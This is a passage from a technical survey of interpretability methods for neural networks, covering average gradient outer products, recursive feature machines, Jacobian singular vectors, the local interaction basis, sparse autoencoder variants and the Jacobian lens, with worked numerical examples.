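4. Replace M with Gˢ, usually with s = ½, and return to step 2.

For the function (w·x)², an accurate fit would give M = (4wwᵀ)^½ = 2wwᵀ. The squared distance between x and z is then 2(w·(x − z))², so inputs that differ only in directions perpendicular to w are at distance zero. On the 121 tabular tasks, the RFM averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for a similar kernel with a fixed M and 79.4% for neural networks. Other researchers have used RFMs as a kind of probe, training them on labelled concepts in language models.

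Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, applied the RFM to arithmetic modulo 61. The input has 122 coordinates, 61 to mark the value of a and 61 for b. The RFM fitted the training data perfectly at every iteration. Its test accuracy stayed near zero for the first eight or so iterations, then rose quickly to 100%. M had been changing steadily throughout that flat period. In the final matrix, the block that links a's coordinates to b's is *circulant*: each row is the previous row shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front, as in

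[c₀ c₁ c₂; c₂ c₀ c₁; c₁ c₂ c₀].

Networks with one hidden layer learned the same kind of structure. For the four arithmetic operations, the correlation between WᵀW and the square root of the networks' AGOP was between 0.92 and 0.96.

This connects the AGOP to the known solution, in which the network represents integers as points on circles. The discrete Fourier transform diagonalises every circulant matrix, so the eigenvectors of M are built from cosine and sine waves. The cosine and sine at a given frequency share an eigenvalue, so G determines the plane they span but not the axes within it. If two frequencies have the same eigenvalue, G determines only the space spanned by both planes, not each plane separately.

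Mallinar and colleagues also tested whether circulant structure is enough for the task by transforming the inputs with a random circulant matrix and training ordinary models on the result. A standard kernel then did better than the RFM. Networks given 17.5% of the examples reached perfect test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while networks with untransformed inputs had not done so after 3,000. The structure is therefore useful whichever frequencies it favours. For subtraction, the researchers prove that a kernel carries out the Fourier algorithm exactly if it has a suitable circulant matrix for each possible answer and is trained on all the examples. The real RFM uses one matrix for all answers and only some of the examples, and they conjecture, but do not prove, that it works in the same way.

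The AGOP can also produce *deep neural collapse*, a pattern seen in deep classifiers. Late in training, activations for examples of the same class tend to converge on a single point, and the points for different classes spread out evenly. The collapse is called deep when it occurs in the intermediate layers as well as the last. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) describes a deep model built without backpropagation. Each layer fits a kernel regression, multiplies the data by the square root of its AGOP and passes the result through a random, untrained nonlinear map. After 18 layers, images of the same class had nearly identical representations. The AGOP step accounted for all of the convergence within classes, and the random map slightly reversed it each time. In ordinary networks started from small weights, most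 of the convergence came from the part of W that determines WᵀW, as the ansatz would suggest. The final layers of a classifier may therefore retain little information beyond the class, which is a reason to apply the method to earlier layers when looking for features.

### Where the ansatz holds

The ansatz is exact when there is one training example and the weights start at zero. Every gradient step changes W by a column vector times xᵀ, where x is the example, so W always has the form uxᵀ and WᵀW is a multiple of xxᵀ. The gradient of f is Wᵀ times another column vector, so it is a multiple of x, and its outer product with itself is also a multiple of xxᵀ. With more examples, the columns differ and the argument fails after one step. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* proves several other cases, most of which train only one layer.

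Tansley and colleagues prove it for linear networks of any depth L, with s = 1/L. Their proof requires the layers to be balanced, meaning roughly that neighbouring layers stretch corresponding directions equally. Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) brings unbalanced layers into balance exponentially fast. Suppose three layers each stretch a direction by 2. The whole network stretches it by 8, so G has eigenvalue 64. WᵀW for the first layer has eigenvalue 4, which is 64 to the power ⅓. The usual choice of s = ½ is therefore right for two linear layers but not for linear networks in general.

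Two counterexamples show what can go wrong in nonlinear networks. Tansley and colleagues consider f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with inputs spread evenly over a square centred on zero. The natural network has one hidden unit for each coordinate, so WᵀW is the identity. The gradient is (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) or (0, 0), each on a quarter of the inputs, and so

G = ¼[2 1; 1 2].

No power of G is proportional to the identity. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues ¾ and ¼, and each is an equal mixture of the two features. But the correlation between the entries of G and WᵀW is exactly 1, because each matrix has two equal diagonal entries that exceed its two equal off-diagonal entries. A high correlation between the matrices is therefore no evidence that their eigenvectors agree, at least in a case as small as this. Adding a third hidden unit with input weights (1, 1) and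 no effect on the output makes WᵀW proportional to G. The function hasn't changed, so whether the ansatz holds depends on how a network implements a function as well as on the function itself.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, construct a case in which even the correlation disappears. The target is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and all but one in 100,000 inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input the gradient is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), because the derivative of x₃x₄ is zero when x₃ and x₄ are both zero. G is therefore concentrated on the first two coordinates, while the weights are concentrated on the other two, because the network also has to fit the rare inputs and x₃x₄ has the much larger coefficient. The cosine similarity between the two matrices was below 0.068.

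Boix-Adsera and colleagues propose a replacement that follows from the fact that training has converged. Let hᵢ be the input to the layer for example i, ℓᵢ the loss on that example and λ the strength of the weight decay. When W has stopped changing, the pull of weight decay exactly cancels the gradient of the loss. Multiplying that condition by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ (∇ₕℓᵢ)hᵢᵀ.

In the same example, the right-hand side had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with WᵀW. It also matched the weights better than the AGOP in most layers of networks trained on two image datasets. They argue that the ansatz usually works because the two expressions are similar in practice, and they found the corresponding terms nearly proportional for a kernel trained on arithmetic modulo 61. But the formula requires labels, weight decay and a network that has finished training, and it matches the weights poorly for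 most of training. *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) places the ansatz within a wider theory, in which activations, weights and gradients become aligned with one another in most hidden layers, and power laws relate them where the alignment breaks.

These counterexamples weaken the ansatz more than they weaken the AGOP as a way of finding features, because G still correctly summarises the network's slopes on the chosen inputs even if the weights have a different structure.

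### Choosing the output, the data and the scale

The features we can find depend on which output we differentiate, as with the difference logit(True) − logit(False) earlier. *AGOP as Explanation* uses the logit of whichever class the network predicts for each image. If we add up the matrices for all the logits, it is worth first subtracting the mean logit from each logit, since raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

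Differentiating a probability is usually a mistake. The slope of a probability p with respect to its logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.999. G averages products of gradients, so this slope is squared, and an uncertain example counts over 60,000 times as much as a confident one with the same logit gradient. The features behind the network's most confident answers therefore contribute almost nothing to G. Gradients of the loss are also close to zero on every example that the network fits well. Differentiating logits avoids both problems, but units that saturate inside the network can still block the gradient.

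A feature shows up in the average only if it affects the output on enough inputs. In the example of Boix-Adsera and colleagues, a separate AGOP for the rare inputs would show x₃ and x₄ clearly. Comparing the result with PCA is also useful. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, study classifiers whose gradients at each training example point along the example itself. They prove that this is optimal, under a limit on the size of the gradients, when the data are too sparse for the examples to constrain one another. For such a classifier, G is a weighted average of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ, so its eigenvectors describe the spread of the training inputs much as PCA would. The alignment grew with the size of the network and shrank when the researchers added altered copies of the training images, so computing G on inputs from outside the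 training set is a safer test.

Centring can refer to two operations. In tests of the ansatz, researchers often subtract the initial weights from W before computing WᵀW. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala found consistently higher correlations when they did this on both sides of the ansatz, and argue that the agreement comes from the changes made by training. Centring the gradients means subtracting their mean before taking outer products, which can remove the directions you are looking for. For example, a linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so the centred gradients are all zero. In the example with two ReLUs, centring the gradients turns G into ¼ of the identity, which no longer singles out the misleading eigenvectors but doesn't single out the right ones either.

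G also does not account for how much the activations vary along each direction. Rescaling it to Σ^½GΣ^½, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, takes this into account. In the earlier example with a 2 × 2 Jacobian, this changes the eigenvalues for (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 from 45 and 5 to 45 and 500, which reverses their order. An eigenvector u of the rescaled matrix corresponds to a change of Σ^½u in the original activation.

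### Steep slopes and equal features

Squaring the gradients gives great weight to rare, large ones. If one input in a thousand has a gradient of length 100 and the rest have length 1, that input contributes 10 to the sum of the eigenvalues and the others together contribute about 1. A simple check is to compute the top eigenvectors on two random halves of the data and see whether they agree. Normalising every gradient to length 1 limits the influence of outliers but discards real differences in sensitivity.

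Neither remedy helps when the slope is steep everywhere but leads nowhere. Tansley and colleagues give the example

f(x) = (1/n)cos(n²x₁) + x₂.

For n = 10 and inputs between −π and π, the first term is a ripple that shifts the output from x₂ by at most 0.1. But its slope reaches 10, so G has a diagonal entry of 50 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, and the top eigenvector points along x₁, which is the wrong direction for almost any purpose. Rescaling by the variance doesn't help, because both coordinates have the same variance. Averaging the gradient over a neighbourhood of each input that is small but wider than the ripple, before taking the outer product, would cancel most of the ripple's contribution. Measuring the effect of a realistic step along each eigenvector would also reveal the problem.

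Mixing is harder to fix. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala trained a network on the sum x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁, using inputs with many other, irrelevant coordinates. The ideal AGOP is zero outside the first five coordinates, so it gives the right subspace. But all five play the same role, and the top eigenvector, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1)/√5, mixes them equally. The eigenvectors of G, like singular vectors, must be perpendicular, so they cannot match features in superposition.

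The individual gradients still contain some of the lost information. For the two ReLUs, a quarter of the gradients are exactly (1, 0) and a quarter are exactly (0, 1), and only the averaging combines them into diagonal eigenvectors. One can therefore use G to find the subspace, then look for clusters among the gradients within it.

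## Singular vectors of the Jacobian between layers

The AGOP starts from a chosen output, such as a logit. We can avoid choosing one by differentiating the whole activation vector at a later layer, which gives the Jacobian J(x). Its top right singular vectors are the directions at the earlier layer that most affect the later one. Each input x has its own Jacobian, so we can decompose the Jacobian of a single input, stack the Jacobians of many inputs into one tall matrix and decompose that, or decompose their average. These methods can give completely different results.

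### One input, a stack or an average

Suppose a layer copies its first coordinate and multiplies its second by 3 on half the inputs and by −3 on the other half. Its Jacobians on the two halves are the diagonal matrices diag(1, 3) and diag(1, −3). A direction for positive sentiment might behave like the second coordinate if a nearby "not" reverses its effect.

Their average is diag(1, 0), which selects the first axis and gives the second no importance at all. The stacked matrix has the rows (1, 0), (0, 3), (1, 0) and (0, −3). Its squared singular values, divided by the number of inputs, are 1 for the first axis and 9 for the second, so stacking ranks the second axis first. The two results differ by the variation between inputs. If J̄ is the average of n Jacobians Jᵢ, then

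(1/n) Σᵢ JᵢᵀJᵢ = J̄ᵀJ̄ + (1/n) Σᵢ (Jᵢ − J̄)ᵀ(Jᵢ − J̄),

which in this example is diag(1, 9) = diag(1, 0) + diag(0, 9). The left-hand side is the AGOP for a vector output, so stacking extends the previous section's method from one output to a whole layer.

| Decomposed matrix | Singular values for the two axes | What a large singular value means |
|---|---|---|
| One Jacobian | 1 and 3 | A strong effect at that input |
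| Stack, divided by √n | 1 and 3 | A strong effect on many inputs or a very strong one on a few, in any output direction |
| Average | 1 and 0 | A strong effect that pushes the later layer the same way across inputs |

For any direction v, the ratio of ‖J̄v‖² to the mean of ‖Jᵢv‖² measures how consistent v's effect is across the Jacobians Jᵢ. It is 1 for the first axis and 0 for the second. When the ratio is low, J̄ understates the effect v has in the individual Jacobians.

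Averaging either Jᵢ or JᵢᵀJᵢ over inputs can also hide directions that matter on particular inputs. Suppose the Jacobians at two inputs are diag(3, 1) and diag(1, 3), so each stretches one axis three times as much as the other. The mean Jacobian is diag(2, 2) and the mean of JᵢᵀJᵢ is diag(5, 5), and both of these scale every direction equally.

All of these decompositions can be computed without forming the full Jacobian. *Power iteration* starts from a random vector v, replaces it with JᵀJv, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. Forward-mode differentiation gives Jv, the change at the later layer, and backpropagation multiplies that by Jᵀ. For the matrix J = [3 0; 4 5] from the first section, starting at (1, 0), the first two steps give vectors proportional to (25, 20) and (41, 40). The second is close to the top right singular vector, (1, 1)/√2. To find several singular vectors, one iterates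 several vectors together and makes them perpendicular after each step. If the Jacobians for different inputs are stacked, one averages JᵢᵀJᵢv over the inputs at each step. If they are averaged instead, one first averages Jᵢv over the inputs, then multiplies the result by each Jᵢᵀ and averages again.

Each transformer layer adds its result to the residual stream, so the Jacobian between neighbouring layers is the identity plus the Jacobian of what the layer added. A direction that doesn't affect what the layer adds has a singular value of 1, not 0, because the residual stream carries it forward unchanged. That direction may or may not affect later layers.

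### Directions in image generators

Image generators were an early and convenient use of these singular vectors, because the effect of moving along a direction is visible in the image. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns a vector of random numbers, called the latent code, into an image. *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement* (2018) decomposes the generator's Jacobian at a single latent code. Small steps along the leading right singular vectors change the image most, and each one changes it along a different left singular vector. These changes are distinct because the left singular vectors are perpendicular, but they need not match separate human concepts. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (2020) describes work on Jacobian decomposition in terms of "left eigenvectors", which can mislead readers. If the Jacobian's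 rows correspond to pixels and its columns to entries of the latent code, the vectors to add to the code are the right singular vectors.

A direction that works at one latent code may fail at another. *Do Not Escape From the Manifold* (2021) treats the intermediate latent space of StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, as curved, and computes a separate basis at each point.

In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues compared Jacobian directions with PCA directions for pictures of faces. A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many steps, and they looked for directions in the deepest layer of the network that removes the noise. PCA over many generated faces gave mostly global changes, such as pose, gender and age. Decomposing the Jacobian for one face by power iteration gave local changes,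 such as closing the eyes, opening the mouth or raising the eyebrows. These changes move few pixels and may account for little of the variation between faces, which would explain why PCA missed them. Directions from one face usually had similar effects on others. But the evidence is mainly example pictures, and a person chose which directions to show.

Later work explains why one step along a singular vector can be enough to edit an image. According to *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (2024), the map from a noisy image to the predicted clean image is nearly linear around each input, and its Jacobian has low rank at some noise levels. Adding λvᵢ to the noisy image then changes the prediction by about λσᵢuᵢ, where vᵢ, σᵢ and uᵢ are the right singular vector, singular value and left singular vector. One can therefore combine edits by adding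 them. To confine an edit to one region, the method uses separate Jacobians for the pixels inside and outside that region. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) also finds low-rank Jacobians in diffusion models and matches their leading singular vectors to recognisable image attributes.

### The local interaction basis

The *local interaction basis* applies stacked Jacobians to a whole network, one layer at a time. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) set out its theory in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that many parameter settings give the same network function, and that the arbitrary choice among them hides the structure of the computation. For example, if two activations h₁ and h₂ are equal on every input, then w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂, not on how it is split between the two weights. A similar freedom arises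 when the gradients passed back to a layer are linearly dependent. The remedy is to describe each layer using only directions that vary across inputs and affect later layers.

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, turned this into a procedure. It starts at the last layer, where it only centres the activations and rotates them to their principal components. It then works backwards, and at each earlier layer:

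1. Run PCA on the activations over a dataset, and drop directions with almost no variance.
2. Whiten the rest, which means rescaling each principal component to variance 1.
3. For every input, compute the Jacobian of the next layer's new coordinates with respect to these whitened ones, and stack the Jacobians.
4. Rotate to the right singular vectors of the stack, and drop those with singular values near zero.
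5. Multiply each coordinate by its singular value, so that its scale reflects its effect on the next layer.

Whitening accounts for how much activations vary along each direction, as the rescaled matrix Σ^½GΣ^½ did for the AGOP. Working backwards through the layers handles directions that the residual stream merely copies to the next layer. Such a direction gets a low score if the next layer's coordinates already exclude it.

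The rotation should also reduce the number of interactions between features, because a singular value decomposition pairs each input direction with a single output direction. Bushnaq and colleagues say this gives the sparsest possible interactions for one input, but they have not proved it for a stack of layers. They measured the interactions with *integrated gradients*, which average the gradient along a path from zero to the actual activation. They then removed the weakest interactions until performance fell.

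The best test with a known answer used five transformers trained on addition modulo 113 with different random seeds. Across the five networks, PCA returned a total of about 14 middle-layer features with no apparent effect on the output, while the local interaction basis returned 3. In the last layer, PCA returned many such features and the local interaction basis returned none. The researchers judged relevance by inspecting the interaction graphs, so the counts are approximate, but the result is what one would expect from a method that takes the next layer into account.

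Removing irrelevant directions did not separate the relevant ones. Among the ten leading features at each of three layers, the researchers counted those with over 90% of their variance at a single frequency:

| Network | Local interaction basis | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | 14 | 16 |
| Seed 1 | 13 | 13 |
| Seed 2 | 18 | 18 |
| Seed 3 | 16 | 16 |
| Seed 4 | 13 | 5 |

The whole advantage comes from the last network. Near-ties between singular values may partly explain this, since they can mix frequencies here as in the AGOP. The interactions were sparser than under PCA in the attention layer of all five networks, but in the MLP layer of only three.

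The basis did better on a small network that sorts CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. At each layer, one direction carried almost all of the distinction between animals and vehicles, which PCA spread over several. The direction in the final layer separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the network's full output. The animal-or-vehicle label explained only 54% of the variance along this direction, so the rest could have been noise or a second feature. When the researchers replaced each activation's component along this direction with the average for the correct group, accuracy on the ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This intervention gives the network part of the right answer, so some improvement was likely for any direction the network uses to distinguish the groups, but the result does confirm that the network uses this one.

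On the language model GPT-2 small, the method gave no useful gain over PCA. A token's position in the text explained about 97% of the variance in the first four directions, and PCA found much the same directions. Most of the other directions had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this did not explain its moderate responses to other inputs. With either basis, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions in attention and MLP layers before the loss rose by 0.1, and the advantage of the new basis was small and noisy. They suspect the cause is the method's assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Whitening allows directions that are not orthogonal in the original activation space, but it can't produce more directions than the layer has dimensions.

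### A Jacobian that reproduces the output

For language models, one can also look for a matrix that reproduces the output instead of predicting small changes to it. The Jacobian of a ReLU network without bias terms already does this, with J(x)x = f(x), because the network is linear as long as the same units stay active. Transformers are not linear in this way because they also multiply activations by other quantities computed from the same input.

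Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, gets round this by treating those multipliers as constants during differentiation. The method freezes the scale factor in each normalisation layer, the attention weights, and the nonlinear factor in each activation function. The forward pass does not change. The result is the *detached Jacobian*, with one matrix Jᵢ⁺ for each input token's embedding xᵢ, and the predicted output vector is

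y = Σᵢ Jᵢ⁺xᵢ.

In models including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, this reproduces the output for the given input with a relative error of about one in a million, close to the rounding error of the arithmetic.

The detached Jacobian describes one forward pass but is a poor guide to the effects of interventions, even small ones. Take the activation function x·sigmoid(x). At x = 1, the sigmoid and the output are both 0.731. The ordinary derivative, which includes the change in the sigmoid, is 0.928. The detached derivative, which freezes the sigmoid, is 0.731, and multiplying it by x gives the exact output. But if x increases to 1.1, the output rises by 0.094, while the ordinary derivative predicts a rise of 0.093 and the detached derivative predicts only 0.073.

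Golden decomposed these matrices for the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", which different models continue with "most", "only" or "Golden". A few singular values are much larger than the rest. A singular vector can be decoded by finding the tokens whose vectors are closest to it. Many of the leading left singular vectors, which lie in the output space, decode to possible next words, such as "most" and "one". Right singular vectors often decode to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", though others have no clear relation to it. When the method is applied to the output of each layer in turn, the early layers give unintelligible tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, words for bridges appear in later layers, followed by places around San Francisco and finally "Golden".

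Many matrices map a given x to a given y, so the near-perfect reproduction is not evidence for these directions. One such matrix is yxᵀ/‖x‖², whose only singular directions are x and y. A decomposition could therefore return the prompt and the answer without revealing anything about the computation. The intermediate layers are more informative because they yield words like "highway" and "exit", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Golden also used a detached Jacobian from the phrase "The Golden Gate" to steer the model on other prompts, and Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. That pilot used the whole matrix, so it didn't test any singular vector separately.

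Because the attention weights are frozen, the detached Jacobian also omits the effect of any feature whose only role is to determine which positions an attention head attends to.

### Singular vectors of attention heads

The features that determine where a head looks may be visible in its weights. For a token with activation r and an earlier token with activation s, the head computes a score rᵀΩs, where Ω is the product of two weight matrices, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights. If the singular value decomposition of Ω has left vectors uₖ, singular values σₖ and right vectors vₖ, then

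rᵀΩs = Σₖ σₖ (r·uₖ)(vₖ·s).

Each term detects one direction in r together with a partner direction in s. The decomposition is of weights rather than a Jacobian. Ω is the same for every input, except that it varies with position in models whose scores depend on position, so there is nothing to stack or average across inputs. The result also doesn't show which activations occur in practice.

Several researchers had noticed that these singular vectors often look like features. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked why. They added an attention head to the toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues, with 20 features in 10 dimensions, and trained it to attend when one particular feature was present in r and another in s. After training, Ω had one large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors aligned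 with the two features. In a larger version, with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head learned 20 pairs of features, and the singular vectors aligned with the features in every pair.

Singular vectors are perpendicular, so this method can only work if the features are nearly perpendicular too. In the toy model, training moved the features that the head used to right angles with the others, which reduces interference, and the remaining features shared the leftover dimensions. A network may therefore keep some of its features out of superposition, and this method can find those.

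A theorem from the same work gives the exact relation for one pair of features, under assumptions similar to the toy model's. If the columns of X are all the features that can appear in r, and x₁ is the one the head needs to detect, then the left singular vector is proportional to (XXᵀ)⁻¹x₁. For example, if the only features are x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the formula gives the direction (0.8, −0.6), which has a cosine of 0.8 with x₁ and is perpendicular to x₂. The head needs to detect x₁ without responding to x₂, so the best direction for detecting x₁ differs from the direction that represents it. Multiplying the singular vector by XXᵀ recovers the direction of x₁. When the features spread evenly in all directions, XXᵀ is a multiple of the identity and the two directions agree. With features as uneven as those the researchers estimated for GPT-2, the average cosine in the toy model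 stayed above 0.75.

The features in real models are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested the match between singular vectors and features indirectly. If they match, and only a few relevant features are present, then only a few terms of the sum should be large. They studied attention heads that earlier work had linked to the task of identifying which of two people receives an object. In the language model Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough to account for why a head attended to one token over others, and the number fell during training. When they rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values, this sparsity disappeared. The largest terms often came from the smallest singular values, so keeping only the top few singular vectors could discard the ones that matter. The results support the match between singular vectors and features but don't show what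 any singular vector represents, and some heads showed much less sparsity than others.

### More features than dimensions

When features do share dimensions, singular vectors fail to separate them. The earlier example has three features in a plane, along unit vectors w₁, w₂ and w₃ at 120° to one another. If the next layer computes ReLU(wᵢ·h) for each, and the features are equally common and appear one at a time, the stacked Jacobian stretches every direction in the plane equally, so its singular vectors are arbitrary. Doubling the weight on the first feature makes w₁ the top singular vector, which is correct. But the second must be perpendicular to w₁, so it points along w₂ − w₃, a mixture of the other two features. Averaging the Jacobians gives the same two directions.

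The Jacobian at a single input does better here. When only the second feature is active, the other two ReLUs are off and the Jacobian's only non-zero row is w₂, so its top singular vector lies exactly along w₂. One could cluster these vectors over many inputs, as with the gradients used to compute an AGOP. However, if the first two features are active together with equal strength, the top singular vector is proportional to w₁ − w₂. Language models probably have many features active at once, so inputs that activate only one would be rare.

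Sparse autoencoders allow more directions than dimensions, but ordinary training ignores what later layers do with the activations. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, show why this matters. In GPT-2, the size of a random change to an activation was only weakly related to its effect on the model's loss, and changes of the same size could differ in effect by up to a factor of 1,000 depending on their direction. They modified a type of SAE that keeps only the k largest entries of z on each input. Their *gradient SAE* keeps the k entries with the largest values of

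zᵢ(1 + β|dᵢ·∇L|),

where dᵢ is the dictionary direction for entry i, L is the model's loss on the next token, and β sets the weight of the gradient. They used β = 100,000 because the slopes are tiny. Suppose one entry has z = 5 and slope 0.00001, and another has z = 2 and slope 0.00009. The ordinary SAE prefers the first. The scores are 5 × 2 = 10 and 2 × 10 = 20, so the gradient SAE prefers the second. The selected entries keep their original values, and training still minimises the reconstruction error.

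To test the directions, the researchers added each one to activations in GPT-2 small and measured the probability of the tokens it pointed towards most. On average, this probability rose more than five times as much as with the ordinary SAE's directions, with less effect on other tokens. Most of the gain came from having fewer directions that did nothing. Human raters found the two SAEs' directions about equally interpretable. With 32 active entries, 34% of the gradient SAE's dictionary was inactive in their test, against 43% for the ordinary SAE and 29% for one trained to preserve the model's output. But the steering test favours directions that promote particular words, and a better score may not carry over to more abstract features. Using the gradient of the loss also gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts with confidence, as with the AGOP.

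In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) use the Jacobian in the training objective. They train one SAE on the input of an MLP and another on its output, and penalise the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the Jacobian between the two sets of features. Each output feature should then depend on only a few input features. Unlike the sum of squares, the sum of absolute values can change when the features are rotated. If the Jacobian is the 2 × 2 identity, rotating the output features by 45° turns its entries into ±0.71, which leaves the sum of squares at 2 and the singular values unchanged. The sum of absolute values rises from 2 to 2.83, so the penalty is lower for the original axes.

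For two dictionaries of 32,000 directions, the full Jacobian would have about a billion entries per token. But only 32 features are active in each dictionary, so at most 32² = 1,024 entries can be nonzero. Training the pair takes about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE. On Pythia-410M, the penalty made the Jacobian much sparser. Reconstruction quality fell only slightly at a suitable penalty strength, and interpretability scores were similar.

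The method also passed the control with random weights, since Jacobians were sparser in trained transformers than in randomised ones, and the penalty made a larger difference in the trained ones. Farnik and colleagues then checked whether the derivatives predict the effect of larger changes. When they reduced an active input feature, typically around 2.5, by 1, the Jacobian predicted the size of the change in the output feature almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs. Many of those pairs may be easy cases in which the predicted and actual changes are both close to zero. Even so, this is better evidence than a slope alone that the missing connections really are missing. The method covers one MLP at a time and does not apply to attention.

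A simpler option is to use the singular vectors before training the SAE. Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, decompose the averaged Jacobian from a layer to the end of the model, the same matrix that the Jacobian lens uses to translate activations into words. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, they kept the top 1,536 of 2,304 right singular vectors (the "live" directions) and discarded the rest (the "quiet" ones). Probes limited to a few coordinates did better on the reduced activations in one benchmark, and about the same or slightly better in another with 113 datasets. The reduction added little in most settings once they trained an SAE. Most of the improvement over other SAEs came from a separate change to the architecture.

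The quiet directions also matter. When the researchers kept only the live part of the activations, the model retained 92% to 95% of the performance that it loses when the activations are set to zero. When they reconstructed the live part with an SAE and added back the exact quiet part, it retained 99%. Noroozi and colleagues point out that a direction with little average effect may still matter in particular contexts. The second axis of diag(1, 3) and diag(1, −3) is the extreme case. Its effects average to zero, so it is classed as quiet even though it has the larger effect on every input.

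## The Jacobian lens: fitting it and reading it

The *Jacobian lens* (J-lens) takes the names of its features from the model's vocabulary, unlike singular vectors, which have no names. It therefore needs no annotated examples, but its basic form covers only single-token concepts. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues published it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, with experiments mostly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper's title refers to a theory of conscious access in the brain, but Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) states that the results do not establish whether Claude is conscious.

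### From an activation to a list of words

Let h_ℓ,t be the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. A small change to it affects the final layer at the same position and, through attention, at later positions t′. The lens averages the Jacobians for all of these effects:

J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

This gives one d × d matrix per layer, where d is the width of the residual stream. To read an activation, we compute

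lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)),

where norm is the model's own final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding matrix. In effect, a single fixed linear map replaces all the later layers. The output is a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens are the reading.

Averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word when a direction is active with how that direction is used in that particular prompt. The average keeps effects that recur across contexts and loses those that change sign. Ostrow and colleagues work out more generally which features survive averaging.

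The lens also gives each token w a vector in activation space. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, write it as

v_w = J_ℓᵀ Γ u_w,

where u_w is the token's row of W_U and Γ is the diagonal matrix of learned gains in the final normalisation. The normalisation also divides by the size of its input, but that factor is the same for every token. Ranking tokens by v_w·h therefore gives the same order as the full lens. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), v_w is also the direction in which a small step raises the token's score fastest on average.

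Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, and the unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "web". If the later layers on average swap the coordinates, then J = [0 1; 1 0]. Ignoring normalisation, J turns the activation (1, 3) into (3, 1), and "spider" ranks first. Without J, "web" would have ranked first. The lens vector for "spider" at this layer is (0, 1), although its unembedding row is (1, 0).

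### Fitting the lens

The published procedure is:

1. Run the model on a prompt and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Pick one coordinate i of the final residual stream, add up its values over all positions, and backpropagate from the sum. A single backward pass gives the gradient at every earlier layer and position.
3. At each layer, average these gradients over positions. The result is row i of the prompt's Jacobian.
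4. Repeat for all d coordinates, then average the matrices over prompts.

Step 2 can include all positions because the terms for earlier positions are zero, since a token in these models cannot affect the ones before it. The procedure sums over later positions, whereas the formula averages over them. If the prompts are equally long and every pair of positions counts equally, this difference only rescales J_ℓ, and the final normalisation removes the scale.

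Fitting the lens takes d backward passes per prompt. Olmo 3 7B, an open model, has d = 4,096, so fitting a lens to it on 1,000 prompts would take about 4.1 million backward passes, though software can run many of them together. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, but in their tests ten sequences were enough to beat the two older lenses described below, and adding more brought modest gains. Once the lens is fitted, reading it takes only one matrix multiplication per layer.

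Later users have fitted lenses on small amounts of text. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fits a lens for Qwen3-8B on 24 texts. An early replication on Qwen 3.6 27B used 25 prompts and reproduced several of the original experiments. The same team fitted a lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on four prompts, which took about an hour on eight GPUs. Neuronpedia, a website for interactive interpretability tools, offers ready-made lenses for 36 models.

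Gurnee and colleagues also varied the recipe and checked how well each version recovered known intermediate concepts. The differences were mostly small.

| Choice | Default for Sonnet 4.5 | Alternative | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target layer | Last but one | Last | The last layer sometimes adds noisy tokens to the readings |
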